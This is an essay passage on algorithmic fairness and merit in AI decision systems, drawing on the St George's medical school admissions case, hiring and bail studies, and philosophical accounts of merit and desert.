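# Meritocracy and fairness as goals for AI decision systems

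## What does it mean to build an AI system to judge by merit or fairness?

People appeal to the ideals of merit and fairness when a good is scarce and somebody has to decide who gets it. Judging by merit means judging people on the qualities that suit them to the position or good. On one common reading, a fair judgement treats like cases alike. Many such judgements now involve decision systems, which are software that scores, ranks or selects people, or advises someone who does. Employers, lenders, courts and hospitals all use them. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) calls these choices "screening" decisions, in which someone must choose among people using only certain features of them, cares about some result such as job performance or loan repayment, and does not know for certain which features predict it. One view holds that decision systems should approximate ideals of merit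 and fairness instead of reproducing people's past choices, including their prejudices. An early case from a London medical school shows why this difference matters.

In the 1970s St George's Hospital Medical School received about 2,500 applications a year, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, and its assessors rejected three-quarters of them on the written form alone. About 70 per cent of the applicants they interviewed got an offer, so most rejections came at the first stage. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and an assessor, wanted to save time on this screening and hoped a program would end inconsistencies between assessors. He studied how he and his colleagues chose, wrote a program that imitated them, and adjusted it until its results matched theirs. In 1979 the school put applicants through both the program and the panel, and the decisions agreed 90 to 95 per cent of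 the time. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening.

The national application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. In late 1986 Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, passed an open office door and saw an administrator entering applications. Collier (2020), in *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, recalls asking him to enter one candidate as a white man, which produced a score of 19, and then to change only the sex and ethnicity, which produced 37. High scores were bad: the school would have interviewed the candidate with 19 and rejected the candidate with 37. The gap of 18 equals the sum of two weights that IEEE Spectrum reports from the official inquiry, 15 points for a non-European name and three, on average, for being a woman. (IEEE Spectrum describes these as points taken off, while in Collier's account they were added. The effect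 on the applicant was the same.)

Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke went to the Commission for Racial Equality, which published its report in February 1988 and found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. Lowry and Macpherson (1988) wrote in *A blot on the profession*, a British Medical Journal editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database, that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. The government told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its procedures (*St. George's Medical School*, Hansard, 1988). The school later offered places to three people it had turned down.

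Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program added no bias and merely reflected what was already in the system. Franglen had set out to match the panel and succeeded, so the fault lies less in his programming than in his choice of what to match.

### What a system can be trained to match

Machine learning automates the fitting that Franglen did by hand, and the logic is much the same. Developers collect records of past cases, each containing features, such as exam grades, place of birth or years of experience, and a value for the target variable, which is the quantity the system is to predict. In a simple model, the program gives every feature a weight, computes a prediction for each past case, measures how far the predictions fall from the recorded values, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It repeats this until the weights settle, and can then score a new person whose target value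 is unknown. The procedure does not distinguish good reasons from bad ones. If a panel marked down applicants with foreign surnames, a weight against foreign surnames reduces the error, so the program will acquire one. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2014) answered advocates who argued that data mining removes human bias by pointing out that an algorithm can inherit the prejudices of the people whose decisions supplied its data.

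Deleting the offending column does not always help, because other columns can serve as proxies for it. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something that nobody can observe directly or that the decision-maker may not use. College grades are a proxy for scholarly achievement, and surname and birthplace were the program's proxies for race. *Study of the influence of a biased database* (2025), which examined algorithms that pick candidates for interview, found support for anonymous CVs. It also found that when variables closely correlated with the deleted ones remained in the data, the predictions stayed close to those of algorithms trained on the full records.

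Somebody has to choose the target variable. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2016), a set of lecture slides, describes the task as translating a practical problem into a question about one variable's value, and warns that the right variable is often not obvious. The choices fall into three broad kinds, which correspond to three forms of automation in the textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* A system can match past human decisions, as at St George's. It can match later outcomes, such as how well a firm's hires performed. Or it can match a standard stated in advance, such as minimum qualifications or a rule for benefit eligibility.

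The difference is easiest to see with an oracle, an AI system that answers questions and leaves the acting to others. Ruth, a hypothetical applicant, is one of 50 people applying to handle claims at an insurance firm. She qualified through evening classes, spent four years out of work looking after her father, and earned one of the best marks on the firm's practical test. An oracle asked "whom would this firm have hired?" ranks her near the bottom, because for twenty years the firm has picked graduates with unbroken careers. That answer may be an accurate forecast of the firm's behaviour. Asked "who would do the job best?", the oracle ranks her near the top, provided that test marks predict job performance and career gaps do not.

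"Who has the fairest claim?" is a different kind of question, because the firm's records don't contain the answer. The oracle first needs a standard to judge by. If the job should go to the best qualified, Ruth ranks about as high as she did on predicted performance. If the standard also allows for how hard a qualification was to get, she may come first. Favouring whoever had been out of work longest would produce another order, in which Ruth might rank high or low.

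An oracle only gives advice, but it effectively makes the decision if nobody questions that advice. IEEE Spectrum reports that many staff at St George's regarded the admissions program as unquestionable and never asked how it distinguished between applicants.

Whether prejudice in the records produces the same prejudice in the system depends on what the system is trained to predict. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, proved this for a model in which a prejudiced decision-maker controls whose outcomes get recorded. Their main example is police searches, but they extend the result to hiring. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the members of two groups, A and B, look identical on paper and would perform equally well on average. Within each group, individual performance is spread evenly between 50 and 60 points because of some quality that a manager can see at interview but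 no file records. The manager hires anyone from A who would reach 55 but, out of dislike, demands 58 from anyone in B. As a result, the manager hires half of A and a fifth of B.

| What the model learns to predict | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the manager would hire the person | 50% | 20% |
| Performance, using only the people hired | 57.5 | 59 |
| Performance, counting everyone not hired as zero | 28.75 | 11.8 |
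| True average performance, for comparison | 55 | 55 |

A model trained to predict the manager's decisions reproduces the manager's dislike of B. A model trained on the performance of the people hired is biased in favor of B, because the few members of B who cleared the higher bar were exceptional and the model predicts the same excellence for everyone with the same file. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal, and in their model it grows as the decision-maker's prejudice grows. A third model, which counts everyone the manager turned away as a failure, reproduces the original bias against B. The groups are equal, but none of the three models predicts that they are.

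The reversal holds only if the decision-maker has seen something useful that the records lack and the outcome itself is measured without bias. Practice also often departs from the set-up. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), a study of screening algorithms, describes it as common to predict the recruiter's decision to interview, and to treat applicants who never got an interview as if they had low potential. Its own models predict which interviewed applicants would be hired, but it acknowledges that managers' discretion also shapes that measure. An "outcome" can therefore be an indirect record of human judgement, which is one of several ways a target variable can be faulty.

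Stated standards avoid that problem because people can read and debate them before anyone applies them. But whoever writes the rule has to foresee the cases it will cover. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes a program for allocating home care in which assessors entered whether an applicant had any foot problems. One assessor entered that a person had none because that person was an amputee.

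### Biased by what standard?

Franglen's program did remove noise, the unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. Two assessors may grade the same form differently, and a single assessor may grade it differently before and after lunch, but a program with fixed rules gives it the same grade every time. Fixing the rules does not remove bias, which is a systematic departure from a stated standard of judgement. Suppose that three assessors give a woman's form 58, 66 and 74 marks, and would have given the identical form from a man 61, 69 and 77. The spread between assessors is noise, and the constant three-mark gap is bias. A program fitted to the assessors' average would eliminate the spread but apply the three-mark gap to every woman. Consistency is worth having, but a program can also apply an irrelevant criterion consistently.

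The words "stated standard" matter in that definition. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, follow the philosopher Thomas Kelly in defining bias as "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard". A symmetry, in this sense, is something that ought to stay the same when something else changes. For example, a coin should land heads as often as tails, and a biased coin violates that symmetry. They prefer this account to a simpler one that defines bias as any deviation from a standard. That definition would count every crime as a bias, because crime departs from the standard of lawful behaviour, and would also count an athlete's poor showing at a trial.

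Collier ran a symmetry test, changing only the candidate's sex and ethnicity and checking whether the program's score stayed the same. It changed by 18 points, so by that standard the program was plainly biased. Franglen's 1979 test used another symmetry, that it should make no difference whether the program or the panel reads the form, and by that standard the program was almost unbiased. The school looks better still on a third comparison, since about 12 per cent of its students had non-European names, against 5 per cent at Westminster Medical School. Lowry and Macpherson caution that little can be concluded from such percentages without the proportion among applicants, which nobody then recorded. The commission therefore recommended that the application form ask about racial origin, since no one can check whether a system treats groups alike without knowing who belongs to them.

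So one program was biased, nearly unbiased or better than its neighbours, depending on the comparison, and people who argue over whether a system "is biased" may agree on the facts. Not every asymmetry is a fault. A hospital should direct scarce treatment to the patients at highest risk, even though this treats patients unequally. Waters and Honenberger advise anyone who alleges bias to specify which symmetry the system breaks and whether breaking it is bad in that setting because the system misrepresents the world, distributes something unfairly, or departs from a sound way of reasoning. The oracle that predicts Ruth's rejection represents the firm accurately, so any complaint against using it to hire people has to be about fairness, and a more accurate forecast of the firm's habits would not answer it.

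The maxim "treat like cases alike" does not settle the matter either, because it does not specify which similarities are relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* observes that both sides in a well-known dispute over software that predicts reoffending could appeal to the maxim.

If a system is no longer meant to copy the old panel's choices, someone has to give it another target, and more data will not supply one. They need to know what merit and fairness are, in enough detail for a program to follow. *Relative notions of fairness*, another textbook chapter, notes that people often take equal opportunity to mean judging applicants only by their present abilities and ambitions; broader views also ask how the applicants came by them. Another question is whether machines can meet such ideals, and whether they do so better than the people they replace. Someone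 must also have the authority to choose the target. At St George's, Franglen largely made that choice, and by Collier's account a senior committee that reviewed his program before the school adopted it saw nothing wrong. And if a system did judge perfectly by merit, would it still give most of the places to people who had the best schooling, and so leave the existing order much as it was?

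## Should AI copy human judgement or improve on it?

Franglen's admissions program treated the panel's past choices as the right answers. A number of lawyers and economists argue that designers should stop doing this wherever a system helps decide who gets a job, a loan or bail. Set out in steps, their argument runs:

1. People's unaided decisions about other people are biased and noisy.
2. A system trained to imitate those decisions inherits the bias.
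3. Developers can give a system a different target, and outsiders can inspect and correct it more easily than they can a human mind.
4. Anyone who can make such decisions less biased and less noisy, without losing something that matters more, ought to do so.

The conclusion is that decision systems should improve on human judgement instead of copying it.

Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, argues in *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (Blog of the APA, 2023) that biases strongly affect even people whose training should protect them, and that algorithms can avoid those biases. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, which he wrote with the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, argues that algorithms can be easier to inspect for discrimination than human decisions. The legal scholar Orly Lobel goes further in *Automation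 Rights* (2024). Where AI outperforms people, she wants a right to demand it, a duty to deploy it and, in some circumstances, a ban on human intervention.

Only the last premise is openly moral. The others are claims about how people and software behave, so evidence can support or undermine them. But calling a decision biased always assumes a standard for how it should be made. The best evidence is about names on job applications, and few people would dispute that an applicant's name ought to make no difference.

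### The evidence about people

Researchers often test for bias in hiring by sending employers matched applications that differ only in a cue such as the applicant's name. The Becker Friedman Institute's *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024) describes the best-known of these correspondence studies, in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers. Applications under names like Emily and Greg drew 50 per cent more callbacks than equivalent ones under names like Lakisha and Jamal.

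In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) ran a far bigger version. They chose 108 of the largest US companies and applied for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each, in different counties. They sent each job four pairs of applications, with a distinctively Black name on one application in each pair and a distinctively white name on the other. They sent more than 83,000 applications and recorded whether the employer made contact within 30 days.

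About 24 per cent of the applications drew a response. A Black name lowered the chance by 2.1 percentage points, from roughly 25 to 23 per cent. This effect is much smaller than the one in the earlier study. Kline and colleagues suggest that very large employers may be less biased than others, and that the high contact rate may also play a part. Discrimination varied widely between firms, and the worst fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers could identify 23 firms as discriminating while expecting only about one of them to be a false alarm. *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024) later graded 97 employers by name.

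The results for sex are stranger. On average men and women did equally well, yet some firms favoured men and others favoured women, with a standard deviation across firms of 2.7 points. Someone who looked only at the labour market as a whole would see no bias at all, which is little comfort to a woman applying to a firm that prefers men. (The researchers could reliably identify only one individual firm here, a clothing retailer that discriminated against men.)

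Outside vendors supply the software behind many firms' hiring websites, so a program rather than a person may have made some of the rejections. The racial gaps varied little from one vendor to another, which makes screening software an unlikely explanation for the differences between firms, though it could still have contributed to the average gap. The gaps were also much smaller at firms whose replies came from a central office, so a company may be able to reduce bias by reorganising its staff, without using AI.

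Researchers need a different study design to measure noise, because they have to see many decision-makers handle comparable cases. Some courts make this possible by assigning cases to judges at random. Over hundreds of cases, each judge gets much the same mix, so any large difference in how often they reach a given decision has to come from the judges. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judging, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that studies of asylum and immigration cases found extreme variation between judges who were assigned cases at random.

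The most informative work concerns bail. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and two colleagues studied New York judges deciding which defendants to release before trial. By law, the judges were to consider little beyond the risk that a defendant would abscond or reoffend. The researchers trained a model to estimate that risk and used it to examine the judges' decisions. Some judges were much stricter than others, which need not be an error. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, a strict judge may prefer jailing some harmless people to releasing some dangerous ones. Such a judge ought to jail everyone a lenient colleague would jail, and then the next riskiest defendants. The stricter judges in New York instead drew their extra detainees from the whole range of predicted risk. Judges in general released defendants with a 75 per cent risk about as often as those with a 48 per cent risk.

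Some of this scatter has a pattern. Sunstein describes a "current offence bias", in which judges give the present charge too much weight, treating high-risk defendants as low-risk if the charge is minor and low-risk defendants as high-risk if it is serious. Judges released almost half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest one per cent, and 56 per cent of those released then failed to appear in court. In a separate study, Ludwig and Mullainathan found that a defendant's mugshot helps to predict the judge's decision even after controlling for race, skin colour and demographics. Judges were more likely to release people who looked well groomed and, for no obvious reason, people with wider faces. A judge may learn something in court that no file records, so a departure from a model's estimate is not always a mistake, but face width is harder to defend as a reason for release.

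Psychologists were comparing experts with formulas long before anyone trained such models. A statistical prediction rule takes a few cues, multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

P = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

Here P is the quantity to predict, such as job performance, each c is a cue, such as a test mark or years of experience, and each w is the weight of that cue. Bhargava and Assadi (2024) review the research in *Hiring, Algorithms, and Choice* and conclude that in a number of fields even simple rules like this do no worse than experts, and sometimes better. In one of their examples, a large 1947 study of enlisted naval personnel, predictions from test scores and interviews together were 30 per cent worse than those from test scores alone.

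St George's might have learned from either of two studies that followed medical students. In 1987 DeVaul and colleagues compared students whom a medical school had accepted at once with students whom it had at first rejected. Academic and demographic factors explained only 28 per cent of the difference between the groups, and preferences that the admissions committee had formed through interviews explained the rest. The two groups then performed about equally well at medical school and in a further year of training. An earlier study followed 24 people whom Yale had accepted and 27 whom it had rejected after interview, all of whom trained elsewhere. It found no significant difference between them, but with so few people it could easily have missed a modest one.

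Bhargava and Assadi slightly overstate the case against interviews. In the meta-analysis they rely on, the correlation between interview ratings and later performance averages about 0.38 for ordinary unstructured interviews and about 0.51 for structured ones, which use set questions and scoring. Interviews therefore do provide information, but interviewers give vivid impressions too much weight, and so can predict performance less accurately than they would have from the file alone.

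The formula's main advantage is that it applies the same weights every time, so a model that copies an expert can outperform the expert. In the bail research, a model trained only to predict the judges' decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges did, probably because a fitted model keeps what those decisions have in common and drops the random variation. Copying human judgement can therefore also improve on it. Imitation can remove noise, as it did at St George's, but not shared bias, which is why the argument's second premise is only about bias.

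Good evidence shows that human judgement is biased and inconsistent, though the size of the problem varies. The average penalty for a Black name at large US firms is fairly small and heavily concentrated in certain firms, while judges disagree widely with one another. Only a direct comparison can show whether a given machine would do better. Sunstein himself says that algorithms are usually not spectacularly superior to people, and that they do well across large populations but cannot be used to predict an individual case with certainty.

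### What inspection can and cannot do

Collier found the bias in Franglen's program by having a clerk enter one candidate twice. A human selection panel can't be tested this way, because its members would probably notice the same candidate appearing again under a different name. Kline and colleagues ran a similar test on employers, but it took 83,000 applications, and the results described firms rather than any single decision.

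*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* builds its argument on this difference. It concedes that algorithms are opaque in one sense, because an investigator cannot tell from the code what a trained system will do and has to run it to find out. But the investigator can run it as often as necessary. The article distinguishes the *trainer*, the program that learns from past cases, from the *screener*, the program that the trainer produces to score new applicants. People make the important choices when they set up the trainer, by deciding what it should predict, which facts about applicants it may use and which past cases it learns from.

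If the firm has kept its records, an investigator can question each of those choices. If a firm trained its system to predict punctuality and claims to value punctuality most, years of appraisals that rewarded something else would be evidence against that claim. The investigator can also repeat the training on the same data. A much more accurate result would suggest that somebody tampered with the original or did a poor job. Finally, the investigator can feed the trainer invented data in which Black applicants are the more productive group. If the resulting screener still ranks white applicants first, something is wrong with it.

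An AI system can also correct bias in human judgement directly. Suppose teachers write weaker references for pupils from one group than for equally able pupils from another. A university that ignores group membership will take the references at face value. A system trained on both group membership and later college grades can learn that a lukewarm reference predicts better grades for a pupil from the first group than for other pupils, and raise its forecast to match. This requires giving the system data on race or sex, which anti-discrimination law often restricts.

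A developer can also set a system to meet a precise balance between aims, which nobody can do with a bench of judges. Sunstein's *Algorithms, Correcting Biases* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2019) reports that when the bail researchers required their model to detain 28.5 per cent of Black and Hispanic defendants instead of 29 per cent, the predicted reduction in crime stayed about the same.

Outsiders can inspect an algorithm for discrimination only if somebody keeps the records and lets them see them. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* warns that without such safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Rejected applicants are in an especially weak position. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) observes that people can hardly assess whether an automated decision discriminated against them when they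 cannot see how it was made. Human decision-makers can also be examined to some extent. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) mentions affidavits, testimony and tests for bias, although it expects these to cost more than examining a model. The premise about inspection holds for a system whose owner must store and disclose its parts, but it may not hold for one locked in a vendor's servers.

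A deeper objection is that using a machine changes what the decision is about. Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to what they call the "Awful Human Argument", which infers that machines will decide better because humans decide badly. They argue that a machine gives more weight to whatever is easy to quantify, so it doesn't simply decide as an unbiased person would. They compare this with law school rankings, which reduce a school to a formula and leave out much of what makes it good.

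The worry that AI systems favour what is easy to measure has lost some of its force, because language models now read references and interview transcripts as readily as exam marks. It still applies to the outcomes that developers train and check these systems against, which are usually numbers or labels, such as sales figures or supervisors' ratings. If the outcome is a crude rating, the system learns to predict that rating, however subtly it reads a reference.

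Lobel argues that critics apply a double standard by listing a machine's faults without comparing it with the people it would replace. She would compare them on performance, reach, openness to explanation, how easily their failures can be traced, how far they can improve and who is liable for their mistakes. That is surely the right comparison, but the result varies by field. Her example of aviation, where rules already require the autopilot for some manoeuvres, is persuasive. On criminal justice, she states that the evidence shows less racial bias where courts use risk-assessment software, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, reviewing the research two years later, found mixed results and at most modest effects on judges' decisions.

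### Modelling people as they are

The opposing view starts from the sensible point that a model of people is useful only if it describes them as they are, prejudices included. *AI is supposed to be biased*, a post from the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, compares a model with the prejudice removed to Soviet plans that would have worked only if a new kind of human being had carried them out.

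The view is strongest when an inaccurate forecast would hurt the people the correction is meant to help. Ruth, the applicant with four years out of work, might ask a careers service which firms are likely to interview her. If the insurance firm rejects everyone with a career gap, she needs to know that. A tool adjusted to ignore the gap would overestimate her chances there, and she would waste an application.

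Correction can also hide an injustice. *Should AI Reflect Us as We Are* (Silk, 2024) gives the example of pictures of chief executives. Women run about ten per cent of the 500 largest US companies, and if image software showed women in the role far more often than that, people might come to believe that the problem had been solved. Silk also cites Gemini, which Google had to suspend after it produced multi-ethnic pictures of German soldiers from 1943. Ludwig and Mullainathan's research on human bias supports the same point. They discovered the effect of mugshots on judges' decisions because they had an accurate model of those decisions. If they had first adjusted the model so that faces made no difference, they would have missed the effect.

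The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates algorithms that allocate benefits and burdens, such as a tool that decides who gets a loan, from algorithms that provide information or carry out a task, such as a search engine. A description should match the facts, but an allocation that matches past practice perfectly can still be at fault, because the practice may have been unjust. The Adam Smith Institute's argument is sound for descriptions, but its post replies to a complaint that was partly about health care and recruitment, where the argument fails by its own standard. An employer wants a hiring tool to assess applicants rather than imitate recruiters, and a prejudiced recruiter's records describe applicants badly, so anyone who wants an accurate picture of applicants should want the effect of their names removed.

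The same software can describe or allocate, depending on its use. An oracle that forecasts whom the insurance firm would hire is describing when Ruth consults it and allocating when the firm uses it to draw up a shortlist. Image software is harder to classify because a picture may or may not make a factual claim. Someone who asks what share of chief executives are women should get the true figure. But if someone wants an illustration of a chief executive for a school leaflet, a picture of a woman doesn't misstate any fact they asked about. A request for a picture of German soldiers in 1943 does concern historical facts, which is why the Gemini pictures looked absurd.

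Most allocating systems also rely on a description, such as an estimate of risk or future performance. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* gives the example of a firm whose hostile workplace lowers the performance of the women it hires. A model trained on the firm's data may predict quite accurately that the next woman will do worse than an equally able man. If the firm acts on that forecast, it penalises women for its own misconduct. But if a developer quietly raises women's scores, the managers may never find out that their workplace is hostile. It would be better to leave the estimate alone, change the decision that follows from it, and tell the managers why the two differ. This addresses Silk's worry while still improving on human judgement. It also fits his remark about predictive policing, that correcting biased crime data does not relieve anyone of the duty to correct the policing.

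### Is a fairer result enough?

Suppose the firm's system predicts performance well and auditors have found no bias in it, but it turns Ruth down. She may still object that nobody listened to her or told her why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls complaints of this type non-comparative. Ruth's complaint is that the firm treated her less well than it should treat anyone, even if it treated nobody else better. Treating every applicant the same way would only wrong more people, and better statistics would not answer her complaint. If she is right, we must also weigh this kind of wrong when we ask whether, in the words of the moral premise, we are losing "something that matters more".

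She might be owed a decision-maker who can take in what she says and respond to it. The philosopher Linda Eggert discusses this demand as "moral receptiveness". Solove and Matsumi make the related claim that decisions about people call for emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. A hearing is valuable partly because it catches mistakes. Any human listener would have seen what was wrong with the home-care record that listed an amputee as having no foot problems. But judges who can respond to remorse can also respond to a tidy haircut, and the studies of interviews suggest that people often take in the wrong things.

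Accuracy aside, the remaining claim is that respect requires those who hold power over a person to answer to that person. It is less clear than it used to be that this requires a human at every stage, because a language model can now listen to an applicant, ask questions and revise its assessment. People who agree about all the evidence may still disagree about whether the model is moved by a moral reason or only produces the output that a moved person would produce. Responsibility is less puzzling, since a program cannot lose its job or pay damages, but a firm can be made to answer for its system's decisions.

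Ruth might ask instead for an explanation. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh has defended a right to one, arguing that people need to understand the rules institutions apply to them in order to protect their own interests. If Ruth is told that the career gap counted against her, and not just that she scored 41, she can challenge the rule, explain the gap or apply somewhere that does not penalize it.

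The standard reply is that human minds are opaque too. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* notes that managers who say they picked "good workers" may be unable to explain what they meant, and cites an eye-tracking study in which recruiters spent an average of six seconds on each CV. Lobel calls the belief that human decisions are easy to understand an illusion, or perhaps a delusion. Research on judges supports this view. In one experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, a rule using only two factors best accounted for the bail decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. US federal courts say they weigh as many as thirteen factors when deciding whether consumers would confuse two trademarks, but they appear to use two.

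This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that people can report accurately on the causes of their own decisions. It is a weaker reply to Vredenburgh, because an explanation also commits the decision-maker to a ground that the loser can contest. An appeal court can overturn a judgment whose stated reasons are legally wrong, whatever the judge was thinking. A decision system can provide such a ground if its owner publishes the rule and sticks to it, which is easy with a short formula and hard with a large neural network. In criminal justice, choosing the formula may sacrifice little accuracy. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find only mixed evidence that machine learning predicts crime better than older statistical methods, perhaps because the data consist of a few simple facts such as age and criminal record. Where complex models predict much better, the owner has to choose between accuracy and explanation.

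Bhargava and Assadi defend the human decision-maker on other grounds. They grant, for the sake of argument, that algorithms predict performance better than interviewers do, and ask why firms should hold interviews at all. They answer with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's three reasons for wanting to make a choice oneself. A choice has *instrumental* value if making it oneself leads to a better result. It has *representative* value if the outcome means something different because of who chose it, as with a present picked by one's partner. It has *symbolic* value if being denied the choice would be demeaning, as it would be for an adult to have a sleep specialist decide their bedtime. Algorithms threaten only the instrumental value of interviews, so people may still have reason to want to choose their own colleagues, even if they choose less well.

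They do not claim this settles the matter. An airline might be right to let an algorithm choose its pilots if the algorithm chose better ones, and where employees already have no say in hiring, handing the choice to software may demean nobody. They also accept that using an outside recruitment agency would sacrifice the same values as using software.

A larger difficulty is that these values belong mainly to the person choosing. Ruth gains little from the fact that her rejection expressed the manager's own taste, and taste is often the problem. Bhargava and Assadi themselves cite research on elite firms whose interviewers favoured candidates with similar hobbies and manners to their own. The argument is most convincing for a small team whose members will spend years together, and it has almost no force in a courtroom, where nobody thinks that a bail decision should express the judge's personality.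 (An interview can help candidates as well, by letting them see whom they would be working with, but a firm could arrange that without letting the conversation affect the ranking.)

As a compromise, they suggest that an algorithm might do the first screening and a person make the final choice. They also note that decision-makers who follow a formula only when they agree with it get worse results overall than those who always follow it. A right of reply avoids much of this problem. Ruth could correct her file, or argue that caring for her father should not count as a gap, and if she won, the system would score her again by the same rule as everyone else. Her second argument, though, is about what should count as a qualification for the job, not about accuracy.

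## What is merit, and why should it decide who gets what?

Whether the years Ruth spent looking after her father should count against her depends on what merit is in a claims handler. Philosophers have long disagreed about merit. Aristotle held that a just distribution gives people shares in proportion to it. If s is a person's share and m their merit, then among three people:

s₁ ÷ m₁ = s₂ ÷ m₂ = s₃ ÷ m₃

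The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meritocracy* (2023) illustrates this with 100 units of some good to be divided among three people, the third of whom has twice the merit of each of the others. Dividing the good in proportion to merit gives the first two people 25 units each and the third 50. Equal shares would be just only if all three had equal merit.

Applying the rule requires knowing that the third person is *twice* as meritorious, which is much harder than knowing that she is better. This difficulty doesn't arise with a job, because it can't be split into four parts. A follower of Aristotle gives the whole job to the best candidate and needs only a ranking.

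The arithmetic doesn't define merit. Aristotle thought merit depended on the good being distributed. The best flutes, for example, should go to the best flute players, even if others come from nobler families. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he wrote that everyone agrees shares should follow merit, but democrats identify it with free birth, oligarchs with wealth and aristocrats with virtue.

The word "meritocracy" is far younger, and it began as a criticism. Left-wing English academics were using it in print by 1956, and the sociologist Michael Young made it famous with his satire *The Rise of the Meritocracy* (1958). As Brouwer recounts in *Meritocracy* (2025), Young's narrator is trying to explain why a populist revolt is about to break out in a society that has replaced an aristocracy of birth with one of talent. The narrator defines merit as intelligence plus effort, "I + E = M", and adds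 that a lazy genius is not a genius at all. (How many hours of effort equal one point of intelligence, the formula leaves open.)

Politicians later used the word as praise. Young (2001), in *Down with meritocracy*, complained that Tony Blair, then prime minister, had adopted it without seeing the danger. Young still thought it "good sense to appoint individual people to jobs on their merit" (quoted in Prospect's *Labour's meritocracy paradox and the legacy of Michael Young*). He objected, according to *The surprising socialist origins of meritocracy*, that the ruling class now used merit to reproduce itself and drew away the people who would once have led the working class. Merit can be a rule for filling a post or a principle for organising a whole society, and many of the best-known objections are to the principle.

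### Two reasons to reward merit

One reason to reward merit is that it gets good results. A hospital that appoints the most skilful surgeon will lose fewer patients. Confucians made a similar argument for government by the able, that officials chosen for talent and virtue would look after the people better than officials chosen for their families. China's imperial examinations, which began under the Sui dynasty (581–618), partly put this idea into practice.

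Brouwer credits the philosopher Norman Daniels with a modern version, in which society benefits when the most capable people hold important positions. Daniels (1996), in *Merit and meritocracy*, asks separately whether superior ability gives someone a claim to a job and whether it gives them a claim to greater rewards for doing it. The argument from results supports the claim to the job much better than the claim to greater rewards. It gives the hospital a reason to appoint the best surgeon, but it gives the hospital a reason to pay her more only if she would otherwise go elsewhere or work less hard.

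The economist Amartya Sen argued that if merit matters because of its results, we can't say who has it until we say which results we want. Durlauf (2026), in *Retrospective Versus Prospective Meritocracy*, shows how much depends on the choice of results, using a model with two students, a better college and a worse one. The invented numbers below give each student's skill on graduation.

| | At the weaker college | At the stronger college | Gain from the stronger college |
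|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger student | 80 | 90 | 10 |
| Weaker student | 50 | 70 | 20 |

Someone who wants to produce the most outstanding graduate possible should send the stronger student to the better college. Someone who wants the weaker student to do as well as possible should send the weaker student there instead. Even a planner who cares only about total skill should send the weaker student to the better college, because that gives 80 + 70 = 150, while sending the stronger student gives 90 + 50 = 140. If the stronger student had gained 30 points there instead of 10, this planner should have sent the stronger student.

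Durlauf calls this view *prospective* because it defines a person's merit as what they would contribute to a stated goal. He contrasts it with a *retrospective* view, on which a college place rewards qualities or achievements the student already has. A retrospective meritocrat gives the stronger student the better college without calculating which assignment would best serve the goal. The prospective view can imply that the weaker student has more merit, which Durlauf concedes sounds strange. It also requires much more knowledge, because the planner has to know how each student would do at both colleges, though each attends only one. Durlauf reports that researchers have little general evidence about who gains most from which college.

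The other reason to reward merit is that people deserve to be rewarded for it. Desert is what a person is morally owed because of what they are or have done, regardless of the rules in force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a race whose rules give every blonde runner a ten-second head start. A blonde narrowly beats a brunette. The rules entitle the blonde to the medal, but the brunette ran faster and deserves it, so the organisers ought to change the rules.

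In *Justice and the Meritocratic State*, the philosopher Thomas Mulligan (2018) argues that justice consists in giving people what they deserve, and that they deserve jobs and income according to their merit. He expects a meritocracy to be efficient, but would defend it even if it were not. His main evidence is that people of many cultures and different political views want rewards to reflect merit.

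That evidence is weaker than it looks. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that people agree on the general idea that everyone should get their due, but disagree about who most deserves a particular job or how much a chief executive should earn. A survey showing that the public favours merit would therefore not help anyone rank fifty applicants. George Sher gives a reason for choosing on merit that does not depend on its popularity. He argues that an employer who looks only at how well applicants would do the work takes them all seriously as agents whose actions make a difference, including those it rejects.

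### When the better worker produces less

In most hiring, the same person should get the job under either justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an exception, in which Daryl and John apply to a widget factory. Daryl is more skilled, faster, more careful and better company. But the workers there are racist toward people of Daryl's race, so he would make fewer widgets an hour than John.

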